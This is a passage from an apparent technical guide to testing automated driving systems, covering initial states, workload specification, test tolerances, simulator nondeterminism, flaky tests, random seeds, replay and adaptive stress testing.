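A warm start means starting the software and then loading chosen values into its memory, such as a position, a list of tracked objects and a current plan. It saves the time of a run-in and lets the tester set up rare states directly. However, the tester may load an inconsistent combination of values that the software would never reach by driving, such as a plan to overtake a vehicle that is missing from the list of tracked objects. If the automated vehicle then fails, the fault may lie in the test rather than in the software.

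The third way is to restore a snapshot, a copy of the whole memory taken at one instant. This comes closest to giving two runs the same hidden state. The copy must include the random generator, the clocks and any messages in transit between programs. In simulation, the tester must also restore the simulated world, and the run will repeat only if the simulator is repeatable. On a track, the restored memory may not match the surroundings. It could contain a record of a pedestrian who has since walked away, or sensor readings that the software rejects as too old. A snapshot also usually stops working when the software changes, so testers cannot rely on it to compare two versions.

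Restarting the computer before every run may miss faults that depend on accumulated tracks or plans. It seems a simpler solution and may make the test repeatable, because the memory begins almost the same each time, but a vehicle on the road rarely meets a difficult situation in the first seconds after starting up.

Hidden state also complicates a plan for saving track time. One expert interviewed by Beringhoff and colleagues wanted to join several scenarios into a continuous chain, so that the vehicle would not have to return to the start after each one. The memory left by each scenario then becomes part of the initial state of the next. If the vehicle brakes hard for a cyclist in the second scenario, it may plan differently in the third. The tester can randomise the order of the scenarios, or leave enough driving between them for the memory to settle, although the extra driving uses up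 some of the time saved.

### The workload

| Element | Example | How to impose it | How to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Straight on at the junction, 600 m in all | Destination and intermediate points | Position log |
| Traffic density | 12 cars per kilometre | Simulated traffic or hired drivers | Simulator log or roadside cameras |
| Sequence of events | A van pulls out, and a cyclist crosses 2 s later | Triggers tied to a time, a place or another event | Time stamp for each event |
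| Sensor data rate | 10 lidar scans per second | Sensor settings, or dropping some scans | Time stamp for each scan |
| Processor load | 80% of capacity | A program that uses up processor time, or extra objects to track | Load, processor temperature, missed deadlines |
| Injected faults | One camera off for 2 s | A software switch or a relay in the cable | Time of the command and time the fault took effect |
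| Duration | 90 s | A rule for ending the run | Clock |

Several of these elements need more than one number. Twelve cars per kilometre could be evenly spaced or bunched in a queue, which give the planner very different gaps to choose from. The tester also has to decide what each event's trigger depends on. One of Beringhoff's experts found a script especially hard to write when a manoeuvre such as a lane change must happen at a certain point on the track, because the script then has to meet that condition as well as those between road users.

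Processor load should have its own entry because it can change the route, as the crowded street did in the alley calculation. A program that just keeps the processor busy makes the load easy to control, but it may use a different part of the computer than processing a real crowd of pedestrians would. Adding simulated pedestrians is more realistic but gives less exact control. Many processors also slow down when they get hot, so the same software may miss deadlines on a summer afternoon that it met in the morning.

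The vehicle affects some of its own workload. If it drives more slowly than expected, it may reach a junction after the lights have changed and meet traffic that the tester did not plan. The tester should therefore record what happened as well as what the script specified. Even in simulation, a script is an unreliable record because, according to one of Beringhoff's experts, simulators interpret the same standard scenario file differently.

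Another difficulty is that the elements of a workload come from different engineering traditions. Engineers who test electronic hardware on a bench describe a test as signals, such as a voltage or a message on a wire, while scenarios describe traffic. One expert admitted to being stuck on how to link the two. A specification that includes both a crossing cyclist and a camera failure must time both on the same clock to establish whether the camera failed before the cyclist appeared.

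### Choosing where to start

The simplest way to choose starting states is to sweep the parameters in regular steps. For pedestrians who cross from the near side in daylight, Euro NCAP's grid combines six car speeds with five impact points along the car's front, which gives up to 30 combinations. The manufacturer predicts the result for each one, and Euro NCAP checks a few at random. Sweeping becomes impractical as parameters are added. Six parameters with ten values each require a million runs, which would take one simulator almost two years at a minute per run.

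Most of those runs would also be uninformative, because the situation would be either easy or hopeless. Chou and colleagues looked for the border between the two using a controlled invariant set, which is a set S of safe states within which a suitable controller can always keep the system. Formally, for every state x in S there is a control u such that, for every disturbance d, the next state F(x, u, d) is also in S. In cruise control, the state consists of the car's own speed, the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed. The control is the force at the wheels, and the disturbance is the acceleration of the car ahead.

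Suppose the car ahead is stationary and the vehicle approaches at 20 m/s. The vehicle needs 67 m to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s², roughly the limit the study treats as comfortable. The study also requires a gap of at least 4 m, so the border is at about 71 m. Almost any controller succeeds from 150 m away, but none can succeed from 50 m without exceeding the braking limit. A start at 72 m leaves hardly any room for error, yet a safe response still exists.

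Whether the car can stop in time from a given initial state depends on how hard the tester assumes it can brake. In the study, the car's physical braking limit is nearly 8 m/s², enough to stop it from 20 m/s in about 26 m. A car starting 50 m away at that speed would therefore fail to stop in time only if it had to brake gently.

The researchers tried the method on driver-assistance software from the start-up Comma AI, using a simplified model of a car. With the car ahead at constant speed, the software broke at least one of the rules on speed and distance from 15% of the starting states inside the set and from 44% of those on its border. With the car ahead braking as hard as the model allowed, the figures were 29% and 48%. There were no crashes, and most of the failures were cases of following too closely.

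Border states did not always expose the most failures. When the car ahead held its speed, one of the simple cruise controllers broke the rules from 42% of the interior states and only 31% of the border states. A controller that started with plenty of room accelerated towards its target speed and then approached the slower car too fast. Chou and colleagues concluded that border states expose failures early in a run, while a well-chosen disturbance exposes failures that build up later. Testers therefore need to vary the workload as well as the initial state.

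The method also helps to avoid failing a vehicle for something it could not have prevented. In a comparison, S-TaLiRo, a tool that searches for failures at random, made Comma AI's software fail in 68% of its attempts, but the failure began inside the invariant set in only 51% of attempts. In the other 17%, a quarter of the failures, nobody had shown that a safe response existed.

The main limitation is that the tester needs a model of the vehicle's motion simple enough to compute the set from. The models in the study had three or four state variables and no hidden software state. The sum e started at zero in each run, so none of the sampled starting states included a controller that had already accumulated an error.

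In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Li, Sifakis and colleagues applied a similar idea to four complete open-source systems: Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots supplied with the simulators CARLA and LGSVL. They reduced traffic to three kinds of situation: following a road, merging into another road and crossing a junction. In each, they placed one vehicle approaching on a route that might conflict with the test vehicle's, and another just beyond the point of conflict. They used the vehicles' speeds and their ability to brake and accelerate to calculate the positions at which the test vehicle could only just proceed safely.

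A simplified junction shows why random testing seldom finds such positions. A vehicle waiting at the line has to travel 17 m to clear the junction. Accelerating at 2 m/s², it needs 4.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 57 m. The hard decisions occur when the approaching car is about that far away. If a tester places the car at random between 0 and 200 m, it lands within 2 m of the critical distance in 2% of runs. If the space beyond the junction, chosen at random from a range of 50 m, must also be within 1 m of the minimum, that happens in 4% of runs. Both conditions hold in about one run in 1,250.

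The calculated configurations exposed accidents, software failures and traffic violations in the four systems. The accidents occurred mainly when a vehicle switched from approaching carefully to trying to cross and overestimated its ability to do so. Because the researchers had chosen only states from which a safe response existed, they could attribute the failures to the driving software. They also argue that a vehicle that passes the most critical case will pass the easier ones, which would greatly reduce the number of tests. This holds only if the vehicle behaves consistently. A randomised planner might pass the hardest case on one run and fail an easier one on the next, so its testers cannot skip the easier cases after a single pass of the hardest.

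*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, March 2026) later proposed treating the entire environment as the test input, meaning everything outside the system that can affect it during the run. Camera images depend on where the vehicle has driven, so a tester cannot choose them in advance but can choose the scene that produces them. The method changes one part of the scene at a time and re-simulates only the part of the run that the change affects. It can search for a failure with a rapidly-exploring random tree, the same kind of tree that some planners use to find a path. In experiments on a simulated car that avoids obstacles with a neural network, the method outperformed the alternatives. Resuming a run partway through requires the system's state at that point, so for an ADS with a large memory the method would depend on good snapshots.

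### How tight the tolerances should be

No track test hits its specified values exactly. Euro NCAP accepts a run if the following quantities, among others, stay within their limits from the start of the test until the car's safety system first intervenes:

| Quantity | Car under test | Dummy pedestrian | Dummy cyclist | Dummy car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 0 to +1 | ±0.2 | ±0.5 | ±1 |
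| Sideways position (m) | ±0.05 (±0.10 in a turn) | ±0.05 crossing, ±0.15 walking along the road | ±0.05 crossing, ±0.15 riding along the road | ±0.10 |
| Sideways speed (m/s) | No limit given | ±0.15 | ±0.15 | No limit given |

The limit on the car's own speed is one-sided, so no car gets an easier test by arriving slowly. Some of these tolerances are close to the measurement error the protocol allows. The car's path may deviate by only 5 cm, but the instruments need only locate the car to within 3 cm, so a car that appears to be 4 cm off its line could be 7 cm off.

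Such tight limits are possible because robots steer the car and work its pedals. Euro NCAP also has a variant in which a human driver takes over shortly before the possible collision. In turning tests, this variant allows a sideways deviation of 40 cm instead of 10 cm, and the point of impact may shift by up to 20% of its reference dimension, such as the car's width. An ADS follows its own line, as a human driver does, so the wider limits are a more realistic starting point for testing it.

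Deliberate variation is much larger than the unwanted variation that tolerances allow. In its robustness tests, Euro NCAP changes the walking pedestrian's speed by +3 or −2 km/h, at least ten times the tolerance. A tester who allowed errors that large could not tell the variants apart.

The new UN rules for automated vehicles, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, take a different approach. Besides the three kinds of test, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 requires a documented safety case showing that the system can drive safely, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that follows vehicle regulation. In March 2026 a co-chair of the group that drafted both texts explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated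 Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers therefore have more freedom to set their own tolerances but also a greater need to justify them.

Details are still emerging. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records that GRVA, the UN working party that adopted both drafts before the forum voted on them, submitted a guidance document to the forum's November 2026 session. The document covers test environments, among other subjects. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also lists an October overview from the European Commission that identifies testing matters the first versions left out. A second phase of work runs to 2028. The European Union's own rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, combine an assessment of the manufacturer's safety evidence with physical tests.

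### A complete specification for a pedestrian crossing

The example below tests whether a driverless vehicle stops for an adult who walks into its lane from the near side in daylight. It takes its geometry from Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), in which a dummy pedestrian starts 4.0 m from the car's centreline and accelerates over the first 1.0 m. The remaining values suit a vehicle 1.8 m wide.

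| Entry | Value | Tolerance or check |
|---|---|---|
| Start of test | The dummy starts to move when the vehicle's front is 40.0 m from the dummy's path | ±0.1 m |
| Vehicle speed | 40 km/h for the last 5 s before the start | ±1 km/h |
| Vehicle position | Middle of a straight lane 3.5 m wide, parallel to its edges | ±0.10 m, ±0.5° |
| Dummy | Adult, in view, walking at 5 km/h after the first 1.0 m | ±0.2 km/h, path within ±0.05 m |
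| Other road users | None within 100 m | Camera record |
| Surroundings | Level, dry asphalt; 5–40 °C; wind below 10 m/s; over 2,000 lux | Readings before each run |
| Software and map | Named versions | Exact match |
| Run-in | Two laps under the ADS, then a 10 s halt 200 m before the dummy's path | Halt ±1 s |
| Localisation | Agrees with the reference instrument | Within 0.10 m |
| Tracks, plan and timers | No remembered obstacle in the lane; plan leads straight on; timers reset | Log check before release |
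| Mission and mode | Destination 300 m beyond the dummy's path; normal mode | Exact match |
| Random generator | A new seed for each run, from a prepared list | Recorded |
| Route and traffic | Straight on, with no moving traffic | Position log |
| Events | The dummy crosses once and walks on until clear of the lane | Time stamps |
| Sensor data | 30 camera images and 10 lidar scans per second | At most 1% lost |
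| Processor load | Normal driving load, with none added | No missed planning deadline before the start |
| Injected faults | None | Fault log |
| End of test | 5 s after the vehicle stops or passes the dummy's path | At most 60 s after release |
| Pass | The vehicle stops before the dummy's path, and the log shows that it detected the dummy and braked for it | Both conditions |

The 40 m follows from the dummy's motion. Accelerating steadily, the dummy takes 1.44 seconds to cover the first metre and reach 5 km/h, then 2.16 seconds to cover the other 3.0 m. In those 3.6 seconds, a vehicle at 40 km/h travels 40 m. If the vehicle did not react, the dummy would be in front of the middle of its bonnet when the vehicle arrived.

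The tolerances are based on how far each error would move that meeting point. An error of 1 km/h in the vehicle's speed changes its arrival time by about 0.09 seconds, and the dummy walks 13 cm in that time. An error of 0.2 km/h in the dummy's speed adds 12 cm, the error in the vehicle's sideways position adds 10 cm, and the error in the starting distance adds about 1 cm. In the worst case the total is 36 cm, or 20% of the vehicle's width, which is the same proportion that Euro NCAP allows in turning tests with a human driver. These tolerances would be too loose if the tester needed to distinguish the middle of the bonnet from a point 20 cm to one side.

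The vehicle can also respond safely. Suppose it does not react until the dummy enters the lane, 1.75 m from the vehicle's centreline, when the vehicle is 14 m away. If its brakes take half a second to act, it has 8.4 m left and must slow at 7.3 m/s², which is hard braking but possible on dry asphalt. A more cautious vehicle might slow down earlier, when it detects the dummy at the roadside. It would then miss the specified speed even though it had arguably driven well, and the tester would have to decide how to treat the run.

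If one value changes, the calculation has to be repeated. In Euro NCAP's faster variant, the dummy accelerates over 1.5 m and then moves at 8 km/h, so it has to start when the vehicle is 27.5 m away. When the dummy enters the lane, the vehicle is less than 9 m from the dummy's path and would have to slow at about 19 m/s², more than twice what the tyres can deliver. To pass, the vehicle has to start braking while the dummy is still at the side of the road.

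## Making runs repeatable in unit tests and simulation

In software, unlike on a track, a tester can sometimes repeat a run exactly. This matters most for debugging. Suppose a simulated vehicle hits a pedestrian, engineers change the planner, and the next run ends without a collision. That result is evidence of a repair only if the old planner would have hit the pedestrian again. Software engineers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others with no change to the test or the system.

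### Settings for a repeatable run

A tester who wants an exact repeat should do the following:

1. Give each module its own random number generator, with its own seed.
2. Log every seed, together with the versions of the software and of the generator.
3. Advance simulated time in lockstep: the simulator moves the world forward by a fixed step, such as 0.05 seconds, and waits for every module to finish before it takes the next step.
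4. Deliver messages between modules in a fixed order.
5. Give the planner a fixed amount of work, such as 300 candidate paths, instead of a time limit.

Giving each module its own random number generator prevents one module's draws from changing another's. If the planner and the simulated traffic share a generator, adding a pedestrian at the far end of the street may use up one extra random number and change every later draw by the planner. The tester can also calculate a fresh seed for each planning round from the run's seed, the module's name and the round number. If a new version of the planner then makes one more draw in round 7, round 8 still starts from the same seed as before.

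Lockstep removes the effect of the computer's speed. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin give the example of a slow computer that takes ten seconds to simulate one second of driving and a fast one that takes two. If any module schedules its work by the real clock instead of the simulated one, the two computers can produce different runs.

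Lockstep and a fixed amount of work also hide overload. The simulated world stands still until the planner has finished, but a real vehicle at 40 km/h travels 4.4 m while its planner takes 0.4 seconds. The tester can add overload to the workload repeatably by cutting the planner's candidates from 300 to 150 or by delaying every plan by 0.4 simulated seconds.

### What still varies

Even with these settings, the operating system can run a program's threads (parts that run alongside each other) in a different order each time. The order can affect the result of a calculation because computers round at each step. In single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1.

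Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, argue that rounding is not itself a source of variation, because the same program on the same hardware makes the same rounding error every time if it performs the operations in the same order. On a graphics processor, that order often changes between runs, because the processor splits a calculation among many cores and cannot generally guarantee the order in which they finish.

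Game engines also add variation between runs. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, whose designers wanted smooth play and had little need for exact repeats. A game engine alternates between updating the physics and drawing the picture. Many engines set the length of the next physics step to the time the last picture took to draw, so a busy computer takes longer steps and calculates a slightly different path. A fixed step removes this effect, but collisions and heavy load can still make runs differ.

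Chance and colleagues measured the remaining variation by running CARLA in lockstep with a fixed step of 0.05 seconds. Cars and pedestrians followed predetermined paths around a T-junction, with no ADS involved, so any variation came from the simulator or the computer. They repeated each test 1,000 times and used other programs to load the processors to as much as 95%. They then calculated the standard deviation of each car's and pedestrian's position across the repeats at every moment. The table gives the largest value in each test.

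| Test | Any load, whole run | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars that collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, whom one car hits | 59 cm | Below a millionth of a centimetre |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Below a millionth of a centimetre | Below a millionth of a centimetre |

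The researchers set a tolerance of 1 cm, and every test met it once they kept the load at or below 75% and ignored everything after a collision. What happens after a collision has to be ignored across the whole scene, because about five seconds after a car hit the pedestrian, an uninvolved car also began to vary between runs. A tester should therefore end the run at the first collision, or at least distrust any later one.

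Other remedies were less effective. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation under load but did not remove it, and tying the simulator to a single processor core gave only a 2% improvement. In an earlier trial, the engine's own determinism options made no significant difference. The 75% limit applies to one computer and an old version of CARLA, so other testers need to find their own. Chance and colleagues recommend changing one suspected cause at a time, starting with fixed paths and treating the ADS as a separate source of variation.

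Rare deviations are easy to miss. In a preliminary experiment, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than 10 cm. At that rate, a tester has a 97% chance of seeing no deviation in ten runs and a 74% chance in 100 runs. The standard deviation can also be small despite such runs. If three runs in 1,000 are 10 cm from all the others, it is only about 0.55 cm, which is within the 1 cm tolerance. Testers should therefore also check the largest distance between any two runs.

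### How often simulated tests are flaky

A deviation of a few centimetres may not affect a test's result, or it may decide whether two cars collide. To see how often results change, Osikowicz and colleagues added the driving model TransFuser++ to CARLA in their 2025 study. This neural network turns camera and lidar data into steering, throttle and braking. They judged it deterministic because its weights were frozen and its randomness could be controlled. They cut the 25 long routes of a standard benchmark into 128 scenarios and ran each one ten times.

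All ten runs gave the same result in 88 scenarios, but the results differed in the other 40 (31.3%), 12 of which produced three or more distinct behaviours. At one four-way stop, the vehicle sometimes passed a red car safely, sometimes got stuck facing it and sometimes hit it. The researchers suspect that small differences in the cars' positions led to different decisions.

The 31.3% can include tests that never switch between pass and fail. The researchers counted violations of eight rules, such as hitting another vehicle or running a red light, and treated two runs as the same behaviour only if every count matched. A scenario is therefore flaky if the vehicle collides once in some runs and twice in others, even though it fails every time. In the most variable scenario, a software bug made the vehicle drive through a street barrier in almost the same way on every run, but CARLA's collision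 sensor reported anywhere from zero to five collisions.

None of the 200 scenarios run in MetaDrive, a lighter open-source simulator, was flaky. At first MetaDrive did not reset properly between scenarios, so the researchers had to reinitialise it explicitly before each one. The comparison with CARLA is only rough, because the MetaDrive tests used a different and much simpler driving model and had no pedestrians or cyclists.

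Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin reported higher figures for both simulators in their follow-up, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They found that 96 of 220 scenarios were flaky in CARLA (43.6%) and three of 1,000 in MetaDrive. Flaky scenarios therefore persisted in the newer version of CARLA they used. The set of scenarios was also different, so the higher rate does not show that CARLA had become less repeatable.

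Other studies report widely varying rates of flaky tests. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), covers five test set-ups in two simulators. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, report that "soft" flakiness, where a test's score varies, affected between 4% and 68% of the tests in the 2023 study, and that "hard" flakiness, where the verdict changes, affected up to 74% in some set-ups. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. A published rate is therefore of little use to a tester with a different simulator, vehicle and pass condition.

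### Finding where two runs part

A tester can measure the problem directly by repeating one case with the same seeds and comparing the trajectories. The follow-up by Osikowicz and colleagues shows how to find the cause as well. They recorded each run as a sequence

o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, …, o_n, a_n,

where o_i is what the driving model observed at step i and a_i is the action it took. They then looked for the first entry at which two runs differed:

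- If o_1 differs, the simulator started the two runs in different states.
- If an action differs after identical observations, the driving model is responsible.
- If a later observation differs after identical observations and actions, the simulator diverged during the run.

In CARLA, all 220 scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three observations, or about a tenth of a second of driving. The researchers concluded that the main cause was the way CARLA sets up a scenario. They had specified the same initial state each time but had not obtained it. In MetaDrive, only 71 of 1,500 scenarios diverged. In 58 of these, the first difference appeared in the first or second observation. In nine it appeared in an action, and in four it appeared later in the simulation.

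To measure how far two runs drifted apart, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of entries (1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions), rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplied the results:

S = ∏ (cos(e_k, e′_k) + 1) / 2.

Here e_k and e′_k are the k-th entries of the two runs. In CARLA the average of S fell below 10% after 12 seconds, but a discrepancy of half a percent per entry is enough to produce a score that low. Twelve seconds at 20 steps a second gives 480 entries, and 0.995^480 is about 0.09. The score is good at detecting that two runs differ but is a poor measure of how much the difference matters, so a tester should also compare positions in metres. Cosine similarity also ignores differences of scale and barely registers very small differences. An undetected difference in what the model observed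 could therefore have caused some of the nine cases that the researchers attributed to the driving model.

The 2025 study recommends, as a minimum, checking 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment. At five minutes a run, these checks take 25 hours.

### What to do with a flaky test

The simplest response to a test whose result changes between runs is to discard it, as the 2022 study of test selection did. This can remove the most useful tests, since results are more likely to change in a scenario where the vehicle narrowly avoids a collision than in one where it has plenty of room.

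Another response is to shorten the test. Valle and colleagues developed a method that removes parts of a failing test and runs the rest repeatedly to check statistically that the same failure still occurs. They tried it on a lift-dispatching system, a wheeled robot and a robot arm. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the removed parts had added randomness unrelated to the failure. The result should carry over to vehicles to some extent, because small differences in a driving simulation also have more time to grow in a long run. But shortening a test can also remove the run-in that gave the planner its memory, so a failure that depends on that memory may no longer occur.

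*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes another option, which is to run each scenario in two simulators and trust the results more when the simulators agree. Running every test twice takes much more computation, and the simulators can agree on a wrong result because both leave out the same thing.

Moving all the tests to a simpler, more repeatable simulator also has a drawback, because testers would miss failures that depend on realistic perception or physics. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) compared realistic simulators with simple ones that give the ADS the exact positions of obstacles and approximate the vehicle's motion. The same scenario could pass in one and fail in the other. They trained a program to predict when the two would agree, used the simple simulator for those scenarios and sent the rest to the realistic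 one. Counting only failures confirmed in the realistic simulator, this method found about twice as many as the realistic simulator alone in the same amount of time. The simple simulator was therefore useful for filtering out uneventful scenarios.

### Whether fixing the seed is enough

In a footnote to their 2025 study, Osikowicz and colleagues say that an ADS may behave randomly but that fixing its random seeds easily controls this. Koopman and Wagner expect fixed seeds to help in unit tests but doubt that they can make a complete system repeatable.

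The best evidence on this disagreement comes from Apollo, whose planning module needs no seed because it always gives the same output for the same input. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) used eight existing programs that search for dangerous situations to generate 6,158 scenarios, of which 658 ended in a collision. They ran those 658 nine more times in Apollo's own simulator. Each repeat reproduced between 86% and 91% of the collisions, and only 471 (72%) occurred every time.

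Seeding the planner could not have helped with the other 187. Apollo's modules, like Talos's, run at their own rates, so small delays change which messages the planner has received when it starts planning. In one scenario, the vehicle usually stopped behind a car at a red light, but in four of 20 runs it pulled up alongside, turned left from a straight-only lane and hit the car.

Huai and colleagues then tested the planner by itself. They recorded the messages from a complete run and worked out which ones the planner had used for each plan. The planner must have started after its trigger message arrived and before the finished plan appeared. Within that interval, it had probably used the newest message of each kind, and it could not have used an older one than it had for the previous plan. When the researchers fed the reconstructed inputs to the planner in order, it reproduced 97% of 231,463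 plans exactly, and the faulty plans behind all 658 collisions reappeared every time. Repeating the complete scenarios reproduced about 0.5% of the plans.

Osikowicz and colleagues are therefore right about a module that receives fixed inputs and does a fixed amount of work, because random draws are then the main remaining source of variation and the seed fixes them. Koopman and Wagner are right about a complete system whose modules run in real time. There, as on the crowded street near the alley, delays affect how many of the seeded draws the planner uses and which scene it applies them to. This fits the finding by Bulat and colleagues that a fixed seed did not reproduce runs in CARLA.

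Tests of an integrated system can still be repeatable. MetaDrive and its driving model formed a complete loop, and the results repeated in 997 of 1,000 scenarios. But that model was a small neural network that the simulator called once per step, far simpler than a full ADS with many modules. To make a full ADS behave as consistently, engineers would have to run all its modules in lockstep and control the order of every message.

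### Replaying a recorded drive

The tests that Huai and colleagues extracted are a form of replay, in which the planner receives recorded messages but its output does not move a vehicle. Testers also replay recorded public-road drives, which contain real traffic and sensor noise. A replay repeats well because the recording never changes, but this also means it cannot respond to what the vehicle does.

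Suppose a vehicle recorded a drive at 40 km/h with another car 10 m behind it. A new version of the software brakes at 3 m/s² at a point where the old version kept its speed. The vehicle should be 1.5 m behind its recorded position after one second and 6 m behind after two. The recorded camera images still show the view from the old position, so obstacles appear closer than they should. If the tester replays only the other road users' tracks and lets the simulated vehicle move freely, the images are no longer a problem, but the car behind does not brake and reaches the vehicle after 2.6 seconds. The simulator then reports a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided.

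A replay cannot continue once the new planner chooses a different route from the recorded vehicle. If the vehicle took a wide road and the planner chooses an alley, the recording has no images of the alley and no record of who was walking there.

A replay is valid until the vehicle's new path differs from the recorded one by more than the tester's tolerance. After that, the tester needs a simulator that can generate new sensor data and road users that react. Individual plans can still be informative, since the tester can see what the planner would do from the recorded position. However, a planner that uses its previous plan as a starting point will be carrying over a plan that the recorded vehicle never followed.

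This also limits what a replay can show about a repair. Huai and colleagues treat a test as failed if the planner produces the same faulty path from the same recorded messages. If an altered planner no longer does so, it would decide differently at that moment, but engineers still can't tell whether it would avoid the collision. It might have approached the junction differently or made another mistake a second later.

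### A fixed seed tests only one draw

Suppose the tester has solved all these problems, so every run with a given seed is identical, and the randomised planner fails on 2% of seeds. If the tester chooses one seed at the start of the project, the planner will probably pass with it, and the test can then pass every night for years without adding any evidence beyond the first run. With a new seed each night, the tester would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one failure in the first 100 nights (1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87).

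A failing seed can also mislead. Suppose the test fails on the chosen seed, and an engineer makes a change that doesn't affect the fault but alters the order in which the planner uses its random numbers. The old seed now effectively gives a new draw, which has a 98% chance of passing, and the engineer may conclude that the fault has gone. To check a repair, the tester should run the new version on many seeds, including some that neither version has used.

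Fixed seeds are still the right tool for reproducing a known failure and examining it in the log. To judge how well the vehicle drives, the tester should use a prepared list of different seeds, as in the earlier specification for a pedestrian crossing. Running two versions of the software on the same list makes the comparison fairer, provided the seeds for each planning round keep the two versions' random draws aligned.

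### Adaptive stress testing

If only a few seeds or sensor errors cause a failure, finding one by random sampling takes a long time. Adaptive stress testing treats the seed and sensor errors as test inputs and searches for values that make the vehicle fail.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "disturbances" for inputs such as an error in a pedestrian's measured position or a sudden change in another car's speed. Let x = (x_1, …, x_t) be the disturbances over a whole run and f(x) the resulting sequence of states. A simple search looks for any x for which f(x) breaks a safety rule. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable such x, since engineers learn little from a crash that requires every sensor to fail at once.

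Written as a reward that the search tries to maximise, the method gives

- 0 when the vehicle reaches a failure state, such as a collision;
- −λ, a large penalty, if time runs out without a failure;
- log p(x_t | s_t) at every other step, where p is the probability (or probability density) of disturbance x_t in state s_t.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is the most probable.

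For example, suppose the errors in a pedestrian's measured position are independent from step to step and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An error of kσ then adds −k²/2 to the reward, apart from a constant. If either one error of 3σ or five successive errors of 1σ would cause a collision, the single error lowers the reward by 4.5 and the five lower it by 2.5 in total. The five small errors are about seven times as likely (e² ≈ 7.4), so the search ranks them higher, but an engineer who tested only large, isolated errors would miss them.

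*Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a common version of the search that uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of possible choices. The program chooses a disturbance for each step, continues the run to its end, and records the total reward. It then spends more of its runs on branches that have scored well, while still trying some it has explored little. The ADS can remain a black box. The program's only inputs are whether the vehicle has failed, how close it came to failing, how probable each disturbance was and whether the run has ended.

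When a simulator does not let the tester set disturbances directly, the search can choose a seed for each step instead. The simulator then draws a disturbance from that seed and reports its probability. For a randomised planner, the seeds for its planning rounds become inputs too. Searching over seeds is harder because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated draws, so the search cannot improve on a near miss by trying nearby seeds. It can still learn which seeds in the early rounds lead the vehicle towards danger, and concentrate on what might happen after them.

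The method depends on repeatable runs. To return to a promising branch, the program often has to replay the same disturbances from the beginning, and a flaky simulator may then reach a different state. Corso and colleagues assume that only disturbances can change the outcome, which is untrue if thread order can change it too. Amini and colleagues found that flakiness can significantly change the results of randomised test generation.

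The search also needs a realistic probability model. Moss and colleagues point out that many simulators do not supply one, and that errors in camera images or lidar data have too many dimensions to search directly. They therefore ran the simulator several times, compared the positions the perception software reported with the true ones, and fitted a model to the errors. If that model underestimates how often the software loses track of a pedestrian, the search may miss the failures most likely to happen on the road.

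A search that targets seeds likely to fail can show that a failing seed exists, but not whether 2% of seeds fail or one in a million. To estimate the failure rate, the tester has to draw seeds from their ordinary distribution and count the failures, or correct mathematically for how the search selected seeds.

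## Getting the vehicle to take the route or manoeuvre under test

If the vehicle takes the wide road in every run, the tester learns nothing about how it handles the alley, even if the runs are identical. New seeds help only if the planner sometimes chooses the alley. If the planner always ranks the wide road higher, the tester has to change the surroundings, the vehicle's instructions, its software or its starting point, and each of these changes limits what the run can show.

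### Six ways into the alley

| Means | Procedure | Cost | What it changes in the thing tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the wide road | Put barriers or a parked lorry across it before the run | Low on a track; a permit and traffic control on a public street | The vehicle no longer chooses between streets |
| Change the map | Mark the wide road as closed in the stored map | Access to the map tools, and a check that the old map is back afterwards | The map no longer matches what the sensors detect |
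| Change the mission | Add an intermediate point inside the alley | Very low, if the ADS accepts such points | The planner finds its own path but not its own street |
| Alter the planner's costs | Make the wide road dearer or the alley cheaper | The developer's help and a separate software version | The vehicle may also drive differently inside the alley |
| Place the vehicle by hand | Push, tow or lift it to a mark in front of the alley, then start the ADS | A crew and several minutes for each run | The vehicle starts from rest with almost no memory |
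| Drive it there and hand over | A person or robot brings it to a set point and speed, then engages the ADS | A driver or robot, and some spoiled runs | The ADS takes over an approach it did not plan |

Changing the mission disturbs the vehicle least, but the tester has to choose any intermediate points carefully. With a single point halfway down the alley, the vehicle may drive along the wide road and enter from the far end. A second point at the near end makes it enter from that end. An ADS may also treat an intermediate point as a stop and halt in the alley.

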